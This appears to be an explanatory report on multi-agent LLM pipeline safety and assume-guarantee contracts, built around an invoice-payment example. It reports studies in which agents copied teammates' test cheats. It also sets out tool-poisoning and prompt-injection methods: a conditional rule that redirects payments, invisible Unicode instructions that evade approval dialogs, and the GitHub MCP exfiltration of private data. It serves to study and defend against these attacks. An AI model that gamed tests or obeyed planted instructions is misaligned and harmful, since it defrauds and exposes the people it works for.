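| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

The reviewer in the last row had rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but a rejected submission still showed the next agent how to pass the test, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw the results cheated.

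Besides the acceptance label, the team instructions stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave only that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty file and no such sentence. An accurate description of how a pipeline accepts work can therefore encourage agents to cheat.

A header describing the shared file as only an account of what teammates had done had little effect on the older model gpt-4.1, reducing cheating from 86% to 80%. A note that the test was faulty reduced it to 44%. The same note helped less with gpt-5.6-luna, where cheating fell from 95% to 81%.

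Two of the experiments compare passing on a full history with passing on a summary. In both, an agent first solved a problem with either an accepted cheat or an empty file in view. The next problem came with an empty file. When the same conversation continued, 70% of the agents that had seen the cheat cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The notes seem to have passed on little of the cheat's influence. A short summary can protect the next agent from a bad example, but it can also omit a caveat that agent needs.

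Agents could also influence each other for the better. In one experiment without acceptance labels, 54 of 84 agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, but only 18 of 84 did when an honest agent had also posted a warning in the team chat. The warning was much less effective when the file marked the cheat as accepted, with 82% of agents still cheating, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

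Vaid also tested 12 larger networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so whether cheating spread depended on the task.

These rates depend heavily on the set-up. An honest agent could not pass the tests, and a teammate's cheat showed a way to pass them. Most experiments planted the first cheat, all of them used programming problems, and most used a single model, so the teammates shared its weaknesses. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated when it saw an accepted cheat, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But that ranking of models may not hold elsewhere. Vaid cites another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats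 far more often than GPT-5.5.

The invoice pipeline could create similar pressure. Suppose a broken check rejects every valid invoice from one supplier, and the shared file shows that another agent got such an invoice through by entering a different supplier's ID. The payer might copy the method, especially if the file marks that payment as successful.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) examines ordinary failures in more than 1,600 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks. Experts used about 150 traces to define 14 types of failure in three groups: problems of system design, poor coordination between agents, and weak verification. A language model then labelled the larger set.

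Poor coordination accounted for about a third of the failures. This category included agents that withheld information, ignored another agent's input or failed to ask for clarification, any of which could cause the losses in the invoice example. It also included agents whose actions did not match their own reasoning, which can happen without any handoff. These are shares of failures, so they do not show how often a handoff loses something. The tasks were largely programming and mathematics, and the models are now old.

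In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025), Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov tested how hostile text affects systems in which some agents read web pages or files and another can run programs. With GPT-4o, attacks through web pages led the system to run the attacker's code in 58 to 90% of trials, depending on how the system coordinated its agents. Some attacks succeeded even when the individual agents resisted prompt injection on their own. An agent could report the hostile text without obeying it, and the coordinating agent could then act on the report as if it came from a trusted source.

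Those rates depended on attacks designed for such systems, a model that is now old, and an agent that could run code. The weakness the attacks exploited can exist without any of these. Testing the reader alone would show whether it obeys a hostile email, but the company also needs to test what the checker and payer do with the reader's report of that email.

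## Can one tool server's text change how an agent uses other tools?

A host usually puts the tool descriptions from every connected server into one context, so one server's text can affect how an agent uses another server's tools. *Tool poisoning* is prompt injection in a tool's metadata, such as its description. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) credits the name to the security company Invariant Labs.

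### How a currency tool can redirect a payment

Suppose the operator of the currency server is dishonest. An attack on the invoice pipeline could go like this:

1. The company connects the currency server. The host requests its list of tools and puts the description of `convert` into the payer's context.
2. Besides an accurate account of currency conversion, the description contains a rule about payments. The rule has a condition (whenever the agent makes a payment), an action (use a different account number) and a plausible reason (a compliance requirement, for example).
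3. A supplier sends an invoice in dollars. The reader extracts the details correctly and the checker approves them.
4. The payer has nothing to convert. Its model reads the approved details, the description of the payment tool and the rule, and calls the payment tool with the attacker's account number.
5. The payment server receives a well-formed call from an authorised client and makes the payment.

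No agent called the currency tool. The currency server sent its list of tools before the invoice arrived and sent nothing else, so a log of calls to that server would be empty.

The wrong account number does appear in the call to the payment tool, so a program that compared each payment with the approved list could block the payment, unless the rule named the account of another approved supplier. Such a payment would meet all three of the company's requirements, because the first requires only that the account be on the list, not that it belong to the supplier who sent the invoice.

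The rule's three-part structure comes from Wang and colleagues, who found that it affects how often attacks succeed. They moved attack text that other researchers had written for tool results into tool descriptions. Against the small model Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on, this text succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for attacks they had designed for descriptions. They suggest that a bare command works in a tool result because it is the newest text in the context and the agent is mid-task. A description arrives before any task, so it needs to state when the command applies.

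The tests covered three kinds of attack. In one, the poisoned tool imitates a common tool, such as a clock, and its description includes an instruction to call another tool first. In another, the tool is disguised as a background check, and its description sets a rule for related actions, such as opening files. The third changes an argument in a call the user wanted, as in the invoice example. It succeeded most often, at 46.7% on average, compared with 36.7% for the imitation and 26.7% for the background check, probably because the call itself matches the user's request and only one value in it is wrong.

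The promotional wording that swayed models in the tests by Faghih and colleagues also occurs in practice. In *TRUSTDESC*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe two real servers that look up programming documentation. One server's description praised its results in superlatives and strongly encouraged models to use it for any task involving code. A model could choose that server even when the user had asked for the other one by name. The wording may have been ordinary marketing, which shows how hard it is to distinguish advertising to a model from attacking it.

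### Routes into the context

A server can deliver hostile text through several fields. The table shows how each could matter in the invoice pipeline.

| Route | When it reaches the model | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tool description | Before any call | A rule changes how the payer fills in a payment |
| Parameter schema | Before any call | A parameter's description asks for bank details the tool does not need, or a default value turns off a safeguard |
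| Tool name | Before any call | The currency server offers a tool with the payment tool's name and receives calls meant for it |
| Annotation | Before any call, if the host includes it | A display title contains an instruction |
| Result | After a call | A sentence beside the exchange rate instructs the payer to use another account |
| Error message | After a failed call | Advice on "fixing" the error leads the agent to make a harmful call |

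In *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, Rashidi (2026) built working examples of attacks through descriptions, schemas, names and error messages. In every case, the text arrived in the form a host would normally pass to its model. Rashidi did not test whether any model followed it.

The server's operator writes the fields an agent receives before it calls a tool, but the text in a result may come from someone else. Even a server run by an honest operator can therefore deliver an attack.

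### An honest server that returned hostile text

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes such a case. GitHub hosts software projects in public or private repositories. Anyone can report a problem with a public project by posting an *issue*. The researchers set up a demonstration account with one public repository and several private ones, and connected GitHub's official MCP server to the Claude Desktop application, running Claude Opus 4.

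They then posted an issue containing hidden instructions on the public repository, as any stranger could have done. When the user asked the agent to look at the open issues, it read the malicious one and collected information from the private repositories. It put that information in a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public repository, where anyone could read about the user's private projects, salary and plan to move to South America.

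The server worked correctly when it returned an issue, gave an authorised agent access to private files, and opened a pull request. Invariant Labs therefore argues that GitHub could not fix the problem by changing the server's code. Claude Desktop asks users to confirm each call by default, but many choose to allow every call.

Invariant Labs proposes limiting an agent to one repository per session. A program can enforce this rule by comparing the arguments of successive calls, without recognising hostile text. The rule would block legitimate work that involves two repositories. In August, GitHub (2025) announced a different protection, which scans tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as credentials. The scan would probably have missed much of what leaked in the demonstration, because a salary is not a credential.

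Like GitHub's server, the mail server in the invoice pipeline returns text that its operator cannot vouch for.

### What the user approves and what the model reads

Many hosts ask the user to approve a server or tool before an agent can use it. Approval helps only if the user sees what the model will read, and MCP does not require the two to match. Rashidi points out that a host shows the description to the user and passes it to the model in separate operations.

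The tool description a user sees can differ from the text the model receives. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, contains a block of "tag" characters that most programs don't display but a model still receives. A user could therefore approve a short, accurate description without seeing an instruction written after it in tag characters.

Rashidi tested eight techniques against two defences, a keyword filter and a simulated approval dialog. Four got past the filter, but only invisible text also stayed out of the dialog. The results were the same with three Python libraries for building servers. The simulated dialog removed invisible characters, so the results assume that real dialogs display nothing for them. A host could reveal the text by showing a placeholder for any character it cannot display, or it could reject the description.

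Users can also miss ordinary text. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven MCP applications in November 2025 for *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*. One of their attacks used a tool that added two numbers but also took a "side note" as an argument. The tool's description contained an instruction for the model to fill the note with the contents of private files. Claude Desktop and Cline included every argument in their approval dialogs, but users had to scroll sideways to read long ones, which someone who approves dozens of calls a day may not do.

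### How often do the attacks work?

For MCPTox, an early large benchmark, Wang and colleagues built more than 1,300 test cases around 45 real servers and ran them on 20 configurations of models that are now old. The attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average, and 72.8% against OpenAI's o1-mini, the most susceptible model. Every model explicitly refused in fewer than 3% of cases. The researchers counted an attack as successful when the model produced the harmful call, and did not check what would happen if a host ran it.

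In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested whether an agent's *framework*, the library that connects the model to its tools, provides any protection against tool poisoning. They ran every combination of 12 set-ups (11 frameworks and one that used OpenAI's programming interface directly), 18 models and 45 attack scenarios, for a total of 9,720 runs.

In each run, the agent had access to an honest server, with tools for reading and writing files and sending web requests, and a malicious server, with tools that contained poisoned text. The user made a harmless request, and the attack tried to make the agent send a planted secret to a web address the researchers controlled. A program at that address logged every request.

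The researchers skipped 268 runs, mostly because some frameworks did not support GPT-5.5, and another 237 ended in errors. Of the remaining 9,215 runs, the attack succeeded in 2,113, or 22.9%. That total combines three levels of evidence:

| Strongest evidence in the run | Runs | Share of successful attacks | Share of all scored runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The secret reached the attacker's address | 255 | 12.1% | 2.8% |
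| A request reached the address, without the secret | 487 | 23.0% | 5.3% |
| The agent made a call the attacker wanted, but no request arrived | 1,371 | 64.9% | 14.9% |

The rate of confirmed theft of the secret was therefore much lower than the headline rate. But many of the calls in the last row could not have produced a request at the attacker's address. In 1,067 cases, the agent called a tool on the malicious server, which recorded the call and returned a fixed reply. A real attacker running that server would have received whatever data the call contained. In another 290 cases, the agent read a planted file, which does no harm unless the contents are then sent elsewhere.

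The overall rate appears stable. When the researchers repeated the whole experiment, the rate changed by 0.1 percentage points, and 93.5% of individual runs had the same outcome.

Attacks through descriptions made up 26 of the 45 scenarios and succeeded in 27.2% of runs. Wording made a large difference, and instructions in Chinese or German that posed as compliance requirements succeeded 66.0% of the time. An attack through annotations succeeded in 24.3% of runs, but that figure comes from a single scenario, so it may reflect the wording more than the use of annotations.

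The scenario that hid its instruction with Unicode encoding failed in all 209 scored runs. Many models may therefore be unable to use text that a user cannot see, although one scenario is too little evidence to rely on.

The choice of model made the largest difference:

| Model | Successful attacks | Scored runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 530 | 1.5% |
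| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 534 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 | 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 | 530 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 114 | 527 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 233 | 533 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 | 493 | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models resisted far better than its older ones, but Mistral Large 3 did worse than its predecessor, so a company cannot assume that upgrading a model will make it safer. It also cannot assume that a model that flags an attack will resist it. Claude Sonnet 5 failed in only 10 runs, but in 4 of them it identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway.

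DeepSeek-R1's attack success rate was 70.9% in MCPTox and 3.6% in Shaikh and Montaruli's study. The two studies used different attacks and definitions of success, and perhaps different versions of the model. Shaikh and Montaruli also did not measure how often agents completed the same tasks without an attack, so a low rate could mean that a model resisted the attack or that it rarely managed to call tools in that set-up.

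The attacks were also the same for every model and drew on published techniques. A model may have seen similar examples in training, and a real attacker could adapt the wording to the model. The lowest rates therefore do not show how the best models would fare against a determined attacker.

### Does the resistance come from the framework or the model?

In their pooled results, Shaikh and Montaruli found little sign that some frameworks make a model safer by filtering out hostile text. Nine of the 12 set-ups, including the one without a framework, had attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and chance could explain the differences among them. The rate varied much more between models, from 0.4% to 49.7%.

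The other three set-ups differed for reasons unrelated to filtering:

- **AG2 (4.6%)** rarely completed the outgoing calls that attacks requested. The model still produced them, so a different way of running calls could have let them through.
- **Pydantic AI (16.6%)** refuses to register two tools with the same name. This stopped 250 runs before the model received anything. Without those runs, its rate would be 25.0%, much like the others.
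- **smolagents (34.4%)** presents tools to the model as Python objects and has the model write code to use them. The researchers think this bypasses safety training that used ordinary tool definitions.

They also read the frameworks' code and found that every framework passed descriptions to the model without checking their content. The code and the similar rates both suggest that when an agent in these nine set-ups ignored a poisoned description, it did so because of the model.

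The framework still had some effect. For a given model, rates across the nine set-ups typically varied by about 10 percentage points, and for Llama 4 Maverick by 36.5. The researchers also had to write code to connect each framework to both servers. For five frameworks, that code kept the malicious tool whenever two tools had the same name, because the framework's own connector would have failed or dropped one of them. With their own connectors, some frameworks might have blocked a few attacks by accident.

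Finished applications may differ from each other more than frameworks do because they add their own instructions, permissions and dialogs. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, the coding application Cursor failed against all four attacks, while Claude Desktop and Continue each stopped three and partly stopped the fourth. The researchers conclude that the choice of application matters more than the choice of model.

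Their evidence does not settle that, because Cursor used its default selection of models while most of the other applications ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, and many of the blocked attacks failed because the model refused. In *MCPSECBENCH*, Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026) found an even wider gap. One prompt injection attack succeeded in none of 15 attempts on Claude Desktop and all 15 on Cursor, but these applications also ran different models.

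An application can still protect users without relying on the model. One attack that Huang and colleagues tested relied on showing the user a link with a misleading label. It failed in two command-line applications because they could not display clickable links.

### Honest descriptions that mislead

Shi and colleagues compared tool descriptions with code on 2,214 servers and found that 35% of the servers had at least one tool with a mismatch. They also found that 11.3% of all the tools had no description. They checked samples of their program's results by hand and found that it had wrongly flagged 8 of 200 tools and wrongly passed 5 of another 200. If those error rates hold for the whole collection, about 13% of the tools with descriptions had a mismatch, slightly more than the 11.2% that the program flagged.

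The most common problem was that a tool's description included something its code didn't do. One tool for submitting orders to a financial exchange was described as asking the user for approval first, but its code submitted the order immediately. Another was described as converting PDF files locally, but it uploaded them to an outside service. A third was described as providing weather forecasts, but it returned exchange rates.

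False promises of approval are especially dangerous in a pipeline. If the payment tool's description falsely says that the server will ask a person to confirm each payment, the payer's model has good reason not to request confirmation itself. Nobody then approves the payment, even though the model followed the description correctly.

An incomplete tool description can also lead an agent to use the wrong tool. Ye and colleagues studied a spreadsheet server with a formula tool that blocked unsafe formulas and a second tool that wrote any data to a cell. The formula tool's description didn't mention the block, so an agent with an unsafe formula tried that tool, got an error, and then used the second tool to write the same formula, bypassing the safety check.

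Such gaps are common. Of the 52 tools they studied, only 16 had complete and detailed descriptions.

### What defences achieve

The simplest defence is to scan descriptions when a server connects. Shaikh and Montaruli wrote a scanner that flags instruction-like phrases, encoded text, and descriptions longer than 500 characters. It caught 20 of their 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions (7.2%). At that rate, 50 harmless tools would produce three or four false alarms on average.

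The search for instruction-like phrases accounted for all 20 detections. Some of the missed attacks arrived outside the description, used another language or phrased the instruction as a policy. Six of the nine false alarms came from descriptions that sensibly recommended another tool on the same server. Good documentation and poisoned text can look alike to a scanner because both influence which tool the model uses.

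Another approach discards the server's description and writes a new one from the tool's code. TRUSTDESC, the system that Ye and colleagues built, does this in three stages:

1. It finds the code that the tool can actually run and removes the rest.
2. It deletes comments, shortens long names and removes promotional words, since an attacker could hide claims in any of these. A language model then writes a description from what remains.
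3. An agent tries out the claims in the description, and the system deletes any that prove false.

An agent completed 84.1% of 208 test tasks with the original descriptions and 87.7% on average with the replacements. The researchers also collected seven known poisoned descriptions, and none of their hostile instructions or promotional terms appeared in the replacements. With Gemini 3 Flash, the process cost about 1.3 cents and took 26 seconds per tool.

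An attacker who knows about the system can still try to influence it through the names of functions and variables. In one test, an AI attacker repeatedly changed those names to make a copy of a tool look better than the original. Over 15 rounds, agents chose the altered copy between 44.7% and 67.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. The rate did not rise steadily, but given the higher values, careful naming may still have some effect.

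The greater limitation is that TRUSTDESC needs the source code. The researchers left out servers that ran remotely or required a paid account. The company in the invoice example cannot see the currency server's code, and even if the operator published it, the company could not easily tell whether the server was running that version. Rewriting descriptions also does not protect against hostile text in results.

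Runtime defences could cover results too. Yang and colleagues tested two of them on 11 types of attack that at least one of the two had shown some ability to detect. On average, the defences succeeded less than 30% of the time.

The company could avoid part of the problem by keeping the currency server's text away from the payer. If the checker passes on an approved amount in dollars, the payer needs only the payment tool, and the host can leave `convert` out of the payer's context. The checker's model would still read the poisoned description and might put the attacker's account number in its approval. To keep that number out of the payment call, ordinary code in the host could insert the supplier's account number from the company's records instead of taking it from a model.

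## What is an assume-guarantee contract, and when do contracts compose?

Keeping the currency tool away from the payer works only if the checker always passes on an amount in dollars. The accounting firm that built the payer relies on the company's staff, who built the checker, to ensure this. An *assume-guarantee contract* records such a dependency by stating what a component will provide (its guarantee) whenever its surroundings meet a condition (its assumption).

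Engineers developed the theory of contracts for ordinary software and hardware. A carmaker that buys subsystems from several suppliers has much the same problem as the company in the invoice example. In *Contracts for System Design* (2018), Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues trace many failures between such firms to incomplete descriptions of a part's operating conditions, including possible interference through a shared resource. In an agent pipeline, the context is such a resource.

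### From one program to many

In 1969 the computer scientist Tony Hoare, building on work by Robert Floyd, described programs with pairs of conditions. The notation {*P*} Π {*Q*} means that if the precondition *P* holds when the program Π starts, the postcondition *Q* holds if and when it finishes. When Π₂ runs after Π₁, their descriptions combine as long as five things are true:

- *P* implies *P*₁
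- {*P*₁} Π₁ {*Q*₁}
- *Q*₁ implies *P*₂
- {*P*₂} Π₂ {*Q*₂}
- *Q*₂ implies *Q*

The conclusion, {*P*} Π₁; Π₂ {*Q*}, describes the two programs together. The line "*Q*₁ implies *P*₂" *discharges* the precondition of Π₂ by showing that Π₁ leaves things in a state from which Π₂ can safely start. Nobody has to look inside either program to apply the rule.

Preconditions and postconditions cover only the start and the end of a run, but agents exchange messages in between. In the early 1980s, Cliff Jones extended the method to programs that run at the same time. His *rely* conditions state how other programs may change shared data during a run, and his *guarantee* conditions state how the program itself may change it. Jayadev Misra and K. Mani Chandy gave a similar proof rule for processes that communicate by messages.

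Abadi and Lamport, in *Composing Specifications* (1993), put the general idea into a Composition Principle with three conditions:

1. If every component gives its guarantee, the whole system gives its own guarantee.
2. Each component's assumption follows from what the system assumes about the outside world, together with the guarantees of the components.
3. Each component gives its guarantee whenever its assumption holds.

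The whole system should then meet its guarantee whenever the outside world behaves as assumed. Hoare's rule is a special case. But the principle does not always hold, because condition 2 allows components to rely on each other circularly.

### A contract as two sets of behaviours

The modern theory expresses all this with sets. A *behaviour* is one complete possible run of a system, such as one trace of the invoice pipeline, including the messages between its agents. A contract is a triple (*V*, *A*, *G*):

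- *V* lists the variables or events that the contract may mention.
- *A*, the assumption, is the set of behaviours in which the surroundings do what the component needs.
- *G*, the guarantee, is the set of behaviours in which the component does what it should.

A component *M* is also a set, containing every behaviour it could take part in if the rest of the system were free to do anything. Connecting two components therefore leaves only the behaviours that both allow, *M*₁ ∩ *M*₂.

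The component meets the contract when

*M* ⊆ *G* ∪ ¬*A*,

where ¬*A* is the set of all behaviours outside *A*. Every behaviour of the component must either fulfil the guarantee or be one in which the assumption fails.

For example, suppose the payer's contract assumes that every approval gives an amount in dollars, and guarantees that every payment copies the amount from an approval. Here are three possible behaviours:

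| Approval | Payment | In *A*? | In *G*? | Does the contract allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4,995 | $4,995 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $4,995 | $5,040 | Yes | No | No |
| €4,500 | $5,040 | No | No | Yes |

A payer that could ever produce the middle row does not meet the contract, even if it usually pays the right amount.

A contract is *consistent* if some component can meet it and *compatible* if some environment can satisfy its assumption. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) write contracts for agents' tool calls in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* and express these conditions as *G* ∪ ¬*A* ≠ ∅ and *A* ≠ ∅. A contract that assumes nothing, requires at least one payment and forbids all payments is inconsistent. A contract that assumes the first invoice is wholly in dollars and also wholly in euros is incompatible, so nobody could use the component as its builder intended.

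A contract allows every behaviour outside *A*, whether or not it belongs to *G*. A *saturated* contract includes all of these behaviours in *G*. A component with behaviours *M* then meets the contract exactly when *M* ⊆ *G*, and the formulas for comparing and combining contracts become simpler.

### Refinement and composition

One saturated contract (*A*′, *G*′) *refines* another, (*A*, *G*), when *A* ⊆ *A*′ and *G*′ ⊆ *G*, meaning that the first assumes no more and guarantees no less than the second. Suppose a new payer handles dollar approvals as the old one did, but also accepts euro approvals and reports each payment to an auditor. Its contract refines the old one, so the company could install the new payer without asking the checker's builders to change anything.

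If two contracts work together, each supplier can separately build to a refinement of its own contract. *Contract Theories* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2015) shows that the refined contracts also work together and that their composition refines the original composition, a property it calls independent implementability.

The *composition* of two contracts is a contract for the connected pair. Its guarantee is easy to find, because both components should keep theirs:

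*G* = *G*₁ ∩ *G*₂.

Its assumption should demand as little as possible from the outside world. It is the largest set *A* for which each component's assumption follows once the other component keeps its guarantee:

*A* ∩ *G*₂ ⊆ *A*₁ and *A* ∩ *G*₁ ⊆ *A*₂.

A few steps turn this into a formula:

1. The conditions are equivalent to *A* ⊆ *A*₁ ∪ ¬*G*₂ and *A* ⊆ *A*₂ ∪ ¬*G*₁.
2. The largest set that satisfies both is (*A*₁ ∪ ¬*G*₂) ∩ (*A*₂ ∪ ¬*G*₁).
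3. Multiplying out gives (*A*₁ ∩ *A*₂) ∪ (*A*₁ ∩ ¬*G*₁) ∪ (*A*₂ ∩ ¬*G*₂) ∪ (¬*G*₁ ∩ ¬*G*₂).
4. In a saturated contract, every behaviour outside *G*₁ lies inside *A*₁, so *A*₁ ∩ ¬*G*₁ is just ¬*G*₁. The same holds for *A*₂ and *G*₂.

The result is

*A* = (*A*₁ ∩ *A*₂) ∪ ¬(*G*₁ ∩ *G*₂).

The part *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂ contains the behaviours in which both assumptions hold, and ¬(*G*₁ ∩ *G*₂) contains those in which at least one component breaks its guarantee. The outside world is not responsible for these violations, so the assumption does not have to exclude them.

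A simplified checker and payer show what the formula does. If the company's order records are correct, the checker guarantees that the approved amount is within the order. If the approved amount is within the order, the payer guarantees that the payment is too. There are eight combinations:

| Records correct | Approval within order | Payment within order | Checker keeps contract | Payer keeps contract | In combined *A* |
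|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Both agents keep their contracts in four of the rows. Among those four, the combined assumption holds only in the top row, where the records are correct. It no longer includes the payer's assumption about the approved amount, because the checker's guarantee covers that. Someone who uses the pair only needs to make sure the records are correct.

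### The invoice pipeline as a chain

The company's three requirements were that every payment call pay(*i*, *a*, *m*) goes to an approved account, is at most the amount on the purchase order for invoice *i*, and is the only payment call for that invoice. Suppose each invoice carries a purchase order number, by which the host looks up the order. The checker then sends the payer an approval, a message that gives an invoice number, an account and an amount. Contracts for the three agents could look like this:

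| Agent | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | **E1:** each email contains one invoice, with its invoice number, order number, account and amount printed on it | **R:** each record it sends to the checker gives these four values as printed |
| Checker | **R**, and **E2:** the company's orders and its list of approved accounts are correct and do not change while an invoice is in progress | **K1:** each approval names an account on the list<br>**K2:** each approval gives an amount in dollars that is at most the amount on the order<br>**K3:** no two approvals are for the same invoice |
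| Payer | **D:** each approval gives an amount in dollars | **P1:** each payment call copies its invoice number, account and amount from an approval<br>**P2:** no two payment calls come from the same approval |

All three agents also assume **E3**, that the host delivers each message once and unchanged, and sends each tool call once. The derivation goes as follows:

1. Given E1, the reader's contract yields R.
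2. Given R and E2, the checker's contract yields K1, K2 and K3.
3. K2 implies D, so the payer's contract yields P1 and P2.
4. Take any payment call pay(*i*, *a*, *m*). By P1, it copies an approval. By K1, the account *a* is on the list, and by K2, the amount *m* is within the order. Any other payment call for *i* would also have to copy an approval for *i*. K3 allows only one such approval and P2 allows only one call from it, so there is no other call.

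The whole pipeline now has its own contract, which assumes E1, E2 and E3 and guarantees the company's three requirements. The vendor, the company's staff and the accounting firm could each work on one row of the table without seeing the others' code.

The currency server has no contract, and for these three requirements it does not need one. If it returned a wrong rate, the checker might approve the wrong number of dollars, but K2 would still keep that number within the order. (The server's text might lead the checker's model to break K2, but then the checker would have broken its contract.)

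If the words "in dollars" are deleted from K2, the checker may approve €4,500 after finding that it is worth less than the $5,000 on the order. The derivation then stops at step 3, because K2 no longer implies D. Without D, the payer's contract places no requirement on its payment calls, so step 4 cannot connect a payment to an approval.

The contracts now allow the earlier overpayment, in which the checker and the payer used different exchange rates. But this time the company can find the gap by reading the contracts, before it pays anyone. It can then restore the deleted words or ask for a payer that accepts euros together with a fixed exchange rate.

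Writing the contracts also makes E3 explicit, and E3 fails when a client resends a call after a lost connection, as MCP requires. The trace would then contain two payment calls for one invoice even if all three agents had met their contracts. Even if the payment server recognised and refused the repeated call, the company would still have to restate its third requirement in terms of completed payments.

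### When an assumption is false

Suppose a supplier sends an invoice without an order number. E1 is then false, so the reader's contract no longer requires anything of it. The reader could invent an order number, and the checker could then compare the amount with somebody else's order. Steps 2 to 4 all depend on R, so the whole pipeline's contract no longer guarantees anything either.

An assumption in a specification can't force anyone to satisfy it. In Abadi and Lamport's example, a keyboard system's specification assumes that the user never presses two keys at once. The system can't control the user, so the specification only means that the system might misbehave if the user does press two keys at once.

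A component should therefore assume as little as possible about people nobody can control. Anyone can email the company, so E1 is a poor assumption. The vendor could drop it and guarantee that, for any email, the reader sends either a record with the four values as printed or a rejection. This contract refines the old one, so the rest of the derivation still works, but it is harder to keep because the reader now has to recognise every email that lacks a value.

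If an assumption can't be removed, a program can check whether it holds. Xiao and colleagues give the example of an agent that issues refunds under a contract. The contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisation information, and guarantees that the agent stays within the authorised limit. Their system checks each tool call and distinguishes a failed assumption, for which the agent is not responsible, from a broken guarantee. When the system runs alongside the agent, it blocks the call in either case.

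The formula *M* ⊆ *G* ∪ ¬*A* also ignores the order of events. Suppose the payer pays an invoice twice at ten o'clock and receives an approval in euros at eleven. The euro approval violates assumption D, so the whole trace lies in ¬*A* and the earlier double payment is allowed. The payer still breaks the contract, because its possible behaviours include paying twice on a day when no euro approval arrives. But someone investigating this trace alone would find no breach.

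Abadi and Lamport closed this gap in *Conjoining Specifications* (1995) with a stronger definition, which requires the guarantee to remain true at least one step longer than the assumption.

The difference affects agent monitors. If the system by Xiao and colleagues ran alongside an agent, it would stop the second payment at ten o'clock, because no assumption had failed by then. If it evaluated the complete trace afterwards, it would report only that the assumption had failed. Xiao and colleagues prove that the two modes agree on violations of safety guarantees when a trace satisfies the assumption, but this trace does not.

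### Components that rely on each other

In the invoice chain, each agent relies only on the agent before it and on the outside world, so ordinary logic is enough to derive the result. If each agent guaranteed to pass on valid work eventually, the same reasoning would show that the company eventually pays every valid invoice.

Circles are harder. Suppose the company adds a step in which the payer sets money aside before it pays, and writes these contracts:

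- The checker eventually sends its approval, assuming that the payer eventually sets the money aside.
- The payer eventually sets the money aside, assuming that the checker eventually sends its approval.

Each agent guarantees exactly what the other assumes, but that doesn't ensure that either will act. One builder could deliver a checker that waits for the money to be set aside and then approves, and another could deliver a payer that waits for the approval and then sets the money aside. Both agents meet their contracts, but when connected they wait for each other forever.

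Now consider an invoice that nobody should pay, and replace "eventually" with "never":

- The checker never sends its approval, assuming that the payer never sets the money aside.
- The payer never sets the money aside, assuming that the checker never sends its approval.

The same two agents meet these contracts, and this time the conclusion is correct, since neither ever acts. (This example translates one by Abadi and Lamport, in which two systems wait for each other's signals.)

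The circular argument works for "never" guarantees because one agent would have to break the contract first. Before the pipeline starts, neither agent has acted. Suppose neither has acted after *n* steps. Then both assumptions have held so far. Each agent must keep its guarantee for at least one step longer than its assumption holds, so neither acts at step *n* + 1. The same argument covers every later step.

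"Never approves" is a *safety property*, which means that something bad does not happen, so an agent that breaks it does so at a definite moment. "Eventually approves" is a *liveness property*, which means that something good happens at some point. An agent that has not approved yet still might, so there is no first moment of breach for the argument to rule out. Abadi and Lamport call liveness failures "sins of omission".

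Their 1993 theorem makes this precise. The Composition Principle mainly requires that all the assumptions be safety properties, though the guarantees may include liveness. The checker can therefore guarantee that it eventually answers every record, as long as it assumes only that the payer never does certain things.

Other researchers found rules for circular liveness, but to break the circle, Amir Pnueli's rule requires an explicit proof by induction, and Eugene Stark's requires additional statements that order the dependencies. Tsay later added composition rules that permit liveness properties in assumptions.

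A deadline is often the simplest remedy. "Approves within a minute" is a safety property, because an agent that misses the deadline breaks it at a definite moment. Suppose both contracts above had a one-minute deadline and the company applied the one-step rule. If the checker waited for a payer that did nothing, both deadlines would pass at the same moment. The checker would have failed no later than its assumption did, so it would have broken its own contract. Its builder could discover this by testing the checker alone.

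### Circular contracts for learning agents

Circular contracts have recently become useful in multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn by trial and error to earn a shared reward. A common safeguard is a *shield*, a program that blocks an agent's unsafe actions. Giving each agent its own shield is difficult when the safety of one agent's action depends on what another does.

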